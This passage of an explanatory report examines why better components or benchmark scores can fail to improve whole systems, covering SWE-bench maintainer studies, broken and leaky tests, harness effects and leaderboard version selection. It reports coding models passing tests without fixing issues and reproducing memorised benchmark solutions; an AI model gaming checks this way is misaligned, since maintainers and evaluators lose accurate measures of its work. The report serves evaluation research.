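The baseline model was trained to minimise error in distance, and the new version to minimise error in disparity. Wu and colleagues tested both on disparity error, then paired each with two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The detection scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects with fewer false alarms.

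| | Baseline | New version | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

When the upstream model improved, three of the four detectors got worse. The fourth, Frustum PointNet for pedestrians, stayed level on this measure but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 on another, for which Wu and colleagues scored the same detections on a map seen from above.

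The car detectors probably failed because of upstream error. The baseline's disparity error was 1.32 for points within 20 metres and about 1.1 for points further away, while the new version's was about 1.2 at every distance. The new version was therefore better on nearby points but worse on distant ones. Most of the cars in the data were fairly far away, where a small error in disparity produces a large error in metres.

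That can't explain the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included pedestrians at all distances. The new version gave a noisier picture of the distant ones, which could have made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To check, they removed all pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data. The detectors could then use the new version's more accurate information about nearby pedestrians, and switching to it raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14.

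This only partly fixed the problem for Point-RCNN, though. It scored 34.20, no better than the 34.42 it had scored with the baseline and the full training data. Frustum PointNet did improve, scoring 46.14 against 43.02.

The experiment is strong evidence that reversals can survive retraining, since the same pipeline ran with only the upstream model exchanged. It is weaker evidence of their size, because the results give one score for each combination, with no margin of error, and the car detectors lost only about one point, although both designs did so. The explanation for the cars is also an inference that no separate experiment tested. The finding is narrow, since the last column of the table shows that every detector would have gained at least 19 points over the baseline with perfect disparities. The harm came from trading accuracy at one distance for accuracy at another, which lowered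 the average disparity error.

### Corrections on top of corrections

Sometimes a team deliberately builds its model on another team's to save time. Suppose one team has a model that predicts how long deliveries take by van, and another team needs predictions for bicycles. Instead of building a full model from scratch, the second team trains a small one to adjust the van predictions. Somebody else then adjusts the bicycle predictions for rainy days. If the van model has always overestimated suburban trips by 10 minutes, the bicycle model will have learned to subtract those 10 minutes. When the van team fixes the error, the bicycle predictions for suburban trips become 10 minutes too short, and so do the rainy-day ones.

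Sculley and colleagues call such a stack a "correction cascade" and warn that it can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any single part more accurate makes the system worse. Retraining both adjustments would fix the problem in the delivery example, so the example isn't self-defeating in Wu and colleagues' strict sense. But the van team may not know that the other models exist. Sculley and colleagues call systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge "undeclared consumers", and the owner can't arrange to retrain them.

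"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests giving the original model enough information to handle both the original task and the variant, or accepting the extra work of a separate model for the variant. A team can also keep using a frozen copy of the old model's output until it has checked the new one, though the copy goes out of date in the meantime. The paper draws on engineering experience and gives no figures for how often chains of models reach a deadlock, where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

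### Chains of language models

Developers who build on language models can upgrade to a newer model by changing one name in a settings file, often without retraining or rewriting the instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured what is lost in such upgrades when the model judges whether documents answer a search. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7 per cent of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly. Llama 3 had misjudged 21.8 per cent of the cases that Llama 3.1 judged correctly, so the upgrade was still worthwhile overall. But a downstream system that relied on the cases only Llama 3 judged correctly would have got worse.

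*MEME* (2026) shows a clearer loss for the whole system. It tests memory systems, which store information and retrieve it when a language model has to answer a question. One experiment replaced the answering model, GPT-4.1 mini, with Claude Sonnet 4, generally the more capable of these two 2025 models, and left the rest of each system unchanged. Overall accuracy fell in three of the six systems: from 0.25 to 0.20 with keyword search, from 0.33 to 0.24 with search by meaning, and from 0.28 to 0.25 with a product called Mem0. It stayed the same in two others, which scored 0.10 or less with either model, and rose from 0.42 to 0.46 in the last. The falls count as reversals only if Claude Sonnet 4's general reputation is accepted as the local score, because the experiment didn't test the two answering models on their own.

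Some of the damage from swapping a model can be temporary. *TeamTR* (2026) trained three language models as a team, then replaced the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The team's score on a mathematics competition immediately fell by 18 per cent, then gradually recovered with further training. First adjusting the new model to the team's way of working, using 500 sample inputs, largely eliminated the drop.

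Further training doesn't always help, as the reward models in the previous section show. Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes a reward model that ranked answers perfectly but gave them very similar scores. Language models trained on it did worse than those trained on less accurate reward models. This kind of training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and scores that hardly differ give it little basis for favouring one answer over another. The upstream test measured only the order of the answers, while the downstream model also depended on the gaps between their scores, which is the kind of mismatch that raises Wu and colleagues' upstream error. However, the perfect reward model was artificial, made by shrinking the differences in the true scores.

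A more capable model can also choose badly for a weaker one. In *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), an agent (a language model that acts step by step) with 7 billion parameters tried to complete simulated household tasks. When it failed, the experimenters repaired the attempt by changing one earlier action, then let the agent continue. After one round of further training, successors of this agent succeeded from the same positions 21 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the original. But when the successors favoured a different repair from the one that worked best for the original, the original's success rate was 61 to 66 percentage points lower with the successors' choice. The successors did about equally well with either repair, so their results couldn't show which one worked better for the original.

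A more common problem may be that improving one model makes little difference to the chain. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built teams in which an orchestrator plans the work and delegates parts of it to helpers that search the web, write code or read files. They varied the sizes of the orchestrator and the helpers and scored the teams on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require such tools.

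| Orchestrator | Smallest helpers (1.7 billion parameters) | Medium helpers (8 billion) | Largest helpers (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, without explicit reasoning | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| 8 billion, with explicit reasoning | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| 32 billion, with explicit reasoning throughout the team | 22.4 | 21.2 | 23.6 |

Replacing the smallest helpers with the largest added 5.4 points when the orchestrator didn't reason explicitly before acting, but only 0.6 when it did. The dip to 21.2 in the last row is too small to treat as a reversal without repeated runs. The figures do support the conclusion that upgrades helped less in some teams than in others.

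Improvements can also overlap. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) started from a simple harness for a coding agent and tested improved versions of four of its parts, one at a time. Three raised the benchmark score, with separate gains totalling 11.1 points. The fourth, a new system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), lowered it by 2.3 points. All four together raised it by 7.3 points. Several of the parts made the agent recheck its work before finishing, so when they were combined, the agent used its limited turns on repeated checks.

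### How often this happens

Nobody knows how common reversals are. In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, Zhang and Chang (2026) reviewed 348 studies of agents in which researchers had replaced one decision-making part, such as the rule for choosing a tool. They examined 94 comparisons and diagnostic results from 42 studies in detail. Only 33 of these ran the whole task with and without the replacement, and only 14 of the 33 reported the uncertainty of the difference. Zhang and Chang also chose the comparisons for particular purposes rather than at random. They therefore decline to estimate how often local scores and task results diverge.

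Even when a system gets better at the whole task, the improved component may not be the cause. In one study in their review, an agent completed more tasks after researchers added a monitor that warned it of errors, along with information on how to recover. Moving the same number of warnings to other moments made no detectable difference. The estimated benefit of the original timing was 0.88 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4.39 to 6.14). The recovery information accounted for the gain that the study could detect, so a team that then built a more accurate monitor might have been improving the wrong component.

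There is also plenty of evidence that better models improve the systems they are part of. Wu and colleagues themselves note that an upstream improvement often benefits the models downstream. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and found that more capable models did better on average under all five structures. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) kept the model that controls a robot's movements and changed only the one that plans its task. Average success rose from 44.3 to 53.3 per cent as the planning model became more capable.

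In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) built a method on the idea that improving one part usually improves the whole if the other parts stay fixed, though they acknowledge that this doesn't always hold. The method picks the best model for each role separately, and it improved accuracy by 5 to 70 per cent over using one model throughout.

One of their test systems shows how easily a team could miss such gains. It finds the right entry in a long table, then solves the arithmetic problem written there, which includes deciding whether 10.9 is greater than 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found every entry but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the problems but picked the wrong entries. The system was perfectly accurate when each model did the job it was good at. But if a team starts with a model that is bad at both jobs, replacing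 only the finder or only the solver gains nothing. The same thing happened in the previous section when only one of two teams adopted a new data format. A search that keeps a new model only when the final score rises would therefore reject both replacements.

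## Benchmark scores and code that maintainers accept

A coding model's output usually goes to a person. The model's developers judge it by a benchmark score, but the software project that uses it needs code that a maintainer will merge. Researchers have compared scores with maintainers' decisions most closely on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. AI companies later quoted scores on it in many model launches.

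### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that people have already dealt with in one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. In an invented example, a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. Years ago a programmer fixed the crash and added a test for it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how evaluators turn such an episode into a score:

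1. They restore the project to its state just before the programmer's fix.
2. They give the model the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests or the fix.
3. The model changes the code. Programmers call a set of changes like this a patch.
4. The evaluators run the tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. In the example, one of these opens the calendar on 29 February.
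5. They run other tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that ordinary dates still work.
6. The model solves the task only if every test passes. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

The programmer's fix is public, so evaluators have to stop the model from looking it up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, blocks network access and deletes any project history that came after the issue, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its account of how it runs the benchmark.

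Suppose the model stops the crash by pasting in 60 lines of leap-year rules, although the project already has a leap-year function. Every test passes, but the maintainer now has to keep two copies of the rules consistent. The score doesn't measure this extra work, any damage to untested parts of the program, or the time someone spends reading the patch.

SWE-bench also leaves out revision, because it scores only the first attempt. In ordinary work, the maintainer would comment "please use the existing function", and the programmer would fix it in five minutes. The benchmark gives full credit for code that a maintainer would send back, without testing whether the model can fix that code after a comment.

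### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the benchmark. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models released between mid-2024 (the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

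The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as such projects normally do, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The projects' usual automatic checks no longer worked on such old versions, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

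Maintainers can disagree about the same code, so METR measured how often they would reject good work. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, METR reports 50 per cent, meaning that they accepted the model's patches half as often as the human ones. The automated scores needed no such correction because every human patch passed the tests.

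On this adjusted scale, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the estimate, was 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

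The baseline of 68 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. By a rough calculation, the true figure could lie anywhere between 55 and 81 per cent. The average gap would still be about 16 points at the low end, and about 30 at the high end.

METR also checked whether the maintainers were rejecting patches only over minor details. The maintainers had rated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable, and human patches averaged about 90 per cent. When METR counted every patch rated above 80 per cent as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

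### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the issue but broke something else. In the most serious cases, the patch passed every test but didn't fix the problem at all.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 did not have many more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many tasks that the older model had failed outright now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

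These reasons point to different faults in the benchmark. When a patch passes but doesn't solve the issue, the tests are incomplete and the score is wrong about what it is meant to measure. Better tests would help with that. When a patch works but repeats 60 lines that the project already has, the tests may be accurate, but the score leaves out the later work this creates for the maintainer.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. It thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. The study used one benchmark with one harness, the issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had merged years before. The newest model in the study is now a year old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*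 reports METR researcher Joel Becker's view that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall would close quickly.

### A level gap, and hints of something more

The automated score rose faster than acceptance did, by 9.6 points a year. If that is right, only part of each gain in the score carried over to code that maintainers accept. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and METR calls the evidence weak. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on this benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance instead gained on the automated score by 12.1 points a year.

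METR also converted both results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
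| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 in this table, the horizon by tests rises from 31 to 39 minutes while the horizon by maintainers falls from 6 to 2. These figures don't establish a reversal. Most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate to get the horizons, and it warns against reading a trend into them. The two models also come from different companies and differ in far more than their scores on one benchmark. Nobody trained a single model harder for SWE-bench and saw its acceptance rate fall.

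Both columns are higher for the newest model than for the oldest, but METR established a large gap between their levels. METR notes that this gap makes the result of its own earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, slightly less surprising.

### When the tests fail correct work

OpenAI found many tests that were too harsh, rather than too generous like those discussed so far. In February 2026 it reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found that 59.4 per cent of the tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable programmer.

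The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One issue, for example, was a request for a diagram tool to read the type labels in a program. The programmer who originally fixed it created a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a function called anything else fails before the tests check its diagrams.

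In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the task had not asked for. In one case, a programmer working on SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues in one pull request. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model can fix the issue described and still fail.

This matters for METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It had checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed, but it had not picked those patches at random. OpenAI's figures imply at least 82 faulty tasks, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark. Even if every model had written a working patch for all of these tasks and failed every time, about 16 points of the 24-point gap would remain. This assumes that maintainers would accept those patches about as often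 as the ones that passed, roughly half on the adjusted scale, which would raise acceptance by 8 points.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, taken from the web framework Django, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning contained information from Django's release notes, which mention the setting. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the original fix when given only a task's ID.

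This is an example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes essentially the same scoring rule, in which new tests must start to pass and old ones must keep passing. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a final human check, marked 200 tasks as broken, and that software engineers marked 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

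Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests were too strict, as before, and others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose looseness as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. The headline figures suggest that broken tasks can also raise a score. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and a model still passes 80.3 per cent of the total, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. It may be passing tests that check too little, or meeting hidden requirements by guesswork or memory.

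The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models got good scores by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a motive to look for tests that unfairly lower their scores. It also published faults that inflate its own models' scores, which makes the audits easier to trust. A buyer would still find a score of 80 per cent hard to interpret. It may overstate the model's ability because maintainers want more than working code and the model has memorised some of the answers, but some tests also fail correct work, which lowers the score. These errors may not cancel out, and they probably differ between models.

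### Scoring code by whether it is fit to merge

One response is to widen what the benchmark measures. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented a test of whether a maintainer would merge a patch. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks and the marking criteria, using projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

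Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed even one of them. Such a patch scores zero. Otherwise, a patch's score depends on how many criteria it meets and how much weight the maintainer gave each one.

Several of the checks cover things that SWE-bench leaves out. The model has to write its own tests, which should fail when the evaluators run them on the old, broken code, because a test that passes there hasn't tested the repair. Another check limits which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. To check readability, a second language model compares the patch with a written description of what the maintainer wants. To address the `get_annotation` problem, a language model can adapt the reference tests to the names the patch uses.

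One task was to send all of a project's warnings, which were printed from many places, through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to also save warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each multi-line warning. The maintainers treated this as a blocker.

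In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. On 27 October Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), whose tasks come from more projects, need larger changes and have 43 per cent more blockers. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the model should find and fix it in both places.

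| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

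The models are the same, so the scores fall because the test is harder. The gap between the best and worst of these models also grows, from less than 11 points on version 1.1 to almost 28 on version 2.0, and SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. Someone choosing a model by the older version could easily have thought that the choice hardly mattered.

The score of 45.5 per cent is the average mark across all patches, with zeros for those that failed a blocker, and not the share that maintainers would merge. A patch can lose marks without failing a blocker, so the share that clears every blocker is probably somewhat higher.

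FrontierCode is also a vendor's own benchmark, and Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates that version "Not enough info" and notes that different models ran in different harnesses. The June announcement is also inconsistent about the benchmark's accuracy. It claims 81 per cent fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-bench Pro in one place, and 81 per cent fewer errors of both kinds in another.

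FrontierCode covers much more of what maintainers care about than SWE-bench does. It records whether a patch meets criteria that maintainers wrote in advance, which approximates a merge decision. Giving maintainers a sample of the patches for blind review, as METR did, would show how close the approximation is. The model still gets no chance to answer a reviewer's comments.

### The same model with two scores

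A score also depends on the harness, which benchmark tables seldom make obvious. METR took its patches from runs by Epoch AI. In February 2026, after those runs, Epoch AI rebuilt its harness and raised its limits, and models then scored significantly higher on the same benchmark.

The clearest case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, gives two results for the same model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in another, called the Provider Adapter.

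| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better with the adapter at the "none" effort setting than without it at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it.

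The harnesses differ in what the model can use from its earlier turns. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes down. The adapter keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI had tried the same two settings in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

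OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its customers do. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any one company's special features keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different systems. A firm that will run GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features wants to know how the two perform together, while someone comparing models from different companies needs the same conditions for all of them. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

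Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol spread through the press, including The Next Web's own coverage. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol.

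A team that saw only Astra's score of 62.7 might spend months training the model to reason better about games, when it could have gained most of the missing points by changing what the software around the model kept. The 37-point difference between Astra's two results isn't a level gap in the sense used here, because both are local scores.

### Choosing the version that scores best

Developers can also raise a score by making many versions of a model and publishing the one that does best. Debate about this practice has centred on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51 per cent.

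*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The paper also found that companies had unequal access to the site's data, and that even limited extra data could improve results on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112 per cent in relative terms, which would raise a 20 per cent win rate to about 42 per cent.

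Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 20 identical versions, each with a true rating of 1,200, and chance in the voting typically moves each measured rating up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 20 ratings will on average be 1.87 times that typical error above the true rating, or about 1,219. If the typical error were 50 points, the highest would average about 1,293.

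The size of the effect therefore depends on how much the ratings vary. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 versions gained about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve and that the gain came entirely from the spread the researchers had assumed. The rebuttal simulated the voting itself with 50 identical versions and found negligible differences. It puts the true effect at a tenth of the claimed one or less.

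In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena also argued that the remaining bias vanishes quickly as new votes arrive after the release. It promised to state openly that every company may test several versions. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena would also mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

Fresh votes remove luck, but they don't help if the versions really differ. Suppose one of the 27 writes longer, friendlier answers with neat headings, and voters like that. It will win the private test and keep winning after release, with an accurate rating. The company has then selected its model for whatever pleases a visitor comparing two answers. If its customers want something else, such as correct answers to tax questions, more votes won't reveal the mismatch. The critics' simulation used identical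 versions, so it doesn't cover this case.

LMArena said its policy was to publish only the score of the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found that reply disappointing. He argued that letting companies enter dozens of models and publish only the winner's score gives them a strong incentive to game the site and hides how the other versions did.

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4, which Willison reproduced, gave a rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model called Maverick. The version that people could download was different. The Decoder reported that Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth with LMArena's "style control" setting on, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. After LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI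 model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection and changed its rules. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to suit human preferences. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark tests. The Next Web reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged its results.

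The fall from second place to 32nd compares two models on one local score, so it is not one of the three findings. A buyer can conclude from it that the published rating belonged to a different product from the one on offer. The experimental version may well have been the better chat assistant. To show a reversal, someone would have had to give both versions to the same kinds of users and find that the experimental one left them worse off despite its higher rating.

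## People as part of the system

Developers usually test a model by giving it a complete question and marking its answer. A person using the model also has to write the question, judge whether the answer is right, and decide what to do with it. The test doesn't measure any of that work, so the model's accuracy doesn't determine how accurate the person will be.

Suppose an insurance clerk uses a model to help her decide 100 claims. The old model is right on 80. The other 20 are all handwritten, and she has learned to decide those herself, getting 18 right, so together they get 98 right. A new model is right on 85 claims, including every handwritten one, so she stops checking. Its 15 errors are all among the typed claims, where she doesn't expect any, and she misses them all. The number of correct decisions falls from 98 to 85, even though the new model is right on 5 more claims than the old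 one.

If the clerk never changes a right answer, the share of claims she gets right is

A + (1 − A) × n × r,

where A is the model's accuracy, n is the share of its errors that she notices, and r is the share of those that she then gets right. For the old model this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.98. With the new model, and the same skill at correcting errors, she would have to notice 96 per cent of them to get back to 98. If she noticed half, she would get about 92 right.

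Comparing the clerk and her model with the model alone can reveal a level gap. Comparing her work with and without the model shows whether it helps her. Detecting an attenuated gain or a reversal requires comparing two models.

### Updates that break a user's expectations

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts, with 95 per cent accuracy, which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and nobody tells her about the change.

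To test whether such an update does harm, they built an online game in which paid workers labelled objects as defective or not. An AI called Marvin gave them advice that was right 80 per cent of the time. The true labels were random, so workers could not learn to label the objects themselves, but they could learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also pay for a guaranteed correct answer, which left them with no profit. Always accepting Marvin's advice earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when to trust it.

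Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. The first group did better than they would have with no update, while the second did worse, even though Marvin was more accurate.

For example, over 100 objects, a worker who knows the old pattern accepts 80 right answers and earns $3.20. Suppose an update moves all 15 remaining errors to objects she trusts, and she carries on as before. She now earns $2.60 from 65 right answers and loses $2.40 on 15 wrong ones, leaving a profit of 20 cents. If she learned the new pattern, she would earn $3.40, so the update reduces her profit only until she learns it.

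This is a reversal, and the experimenters controlled the update that caused it. However, the game penalised errors unusually heavily and included only 75 objects after the update. The workers' scores dipped and then settled as they learned the new pattern, so the harm might have shrunk in a longer game. Engineers can retrain a downstream model before deploying a self-defeating improvement, but a person who gets no warning of an update has to adapt to it by making mistakes.

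Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. In the insurance example, the new model keeps 65 of the old one's 80 right answers, a score of 0.81. They also trained models on 200 real cases to predict reoffending, loan defaults or deaths in hospital, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions. Performance rose every time, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the new model failed on 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right.

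Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because it takes no account of the previous version. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors that the old model hadn't made, and found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Different users rely on different parts of a model's behaviour. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20 per cent on average, and by up to 300 per cent for some users.

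### The most accurate model and the best teammate

A model can work poorly with a person even if nobody updates it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who sees a model's recommendation and its stated confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself. In the paper's main setting, a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. She is always right when she solves a case herself, but ½ is deducted for the effort.

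Solving a case herself therefore always yields ½. If she accepts a recommendation that is right with probability p, she can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The two are equal at p = 0.75, so she accepts when the model's confidence is at least 75 per cent and solves the case herself otherwise.

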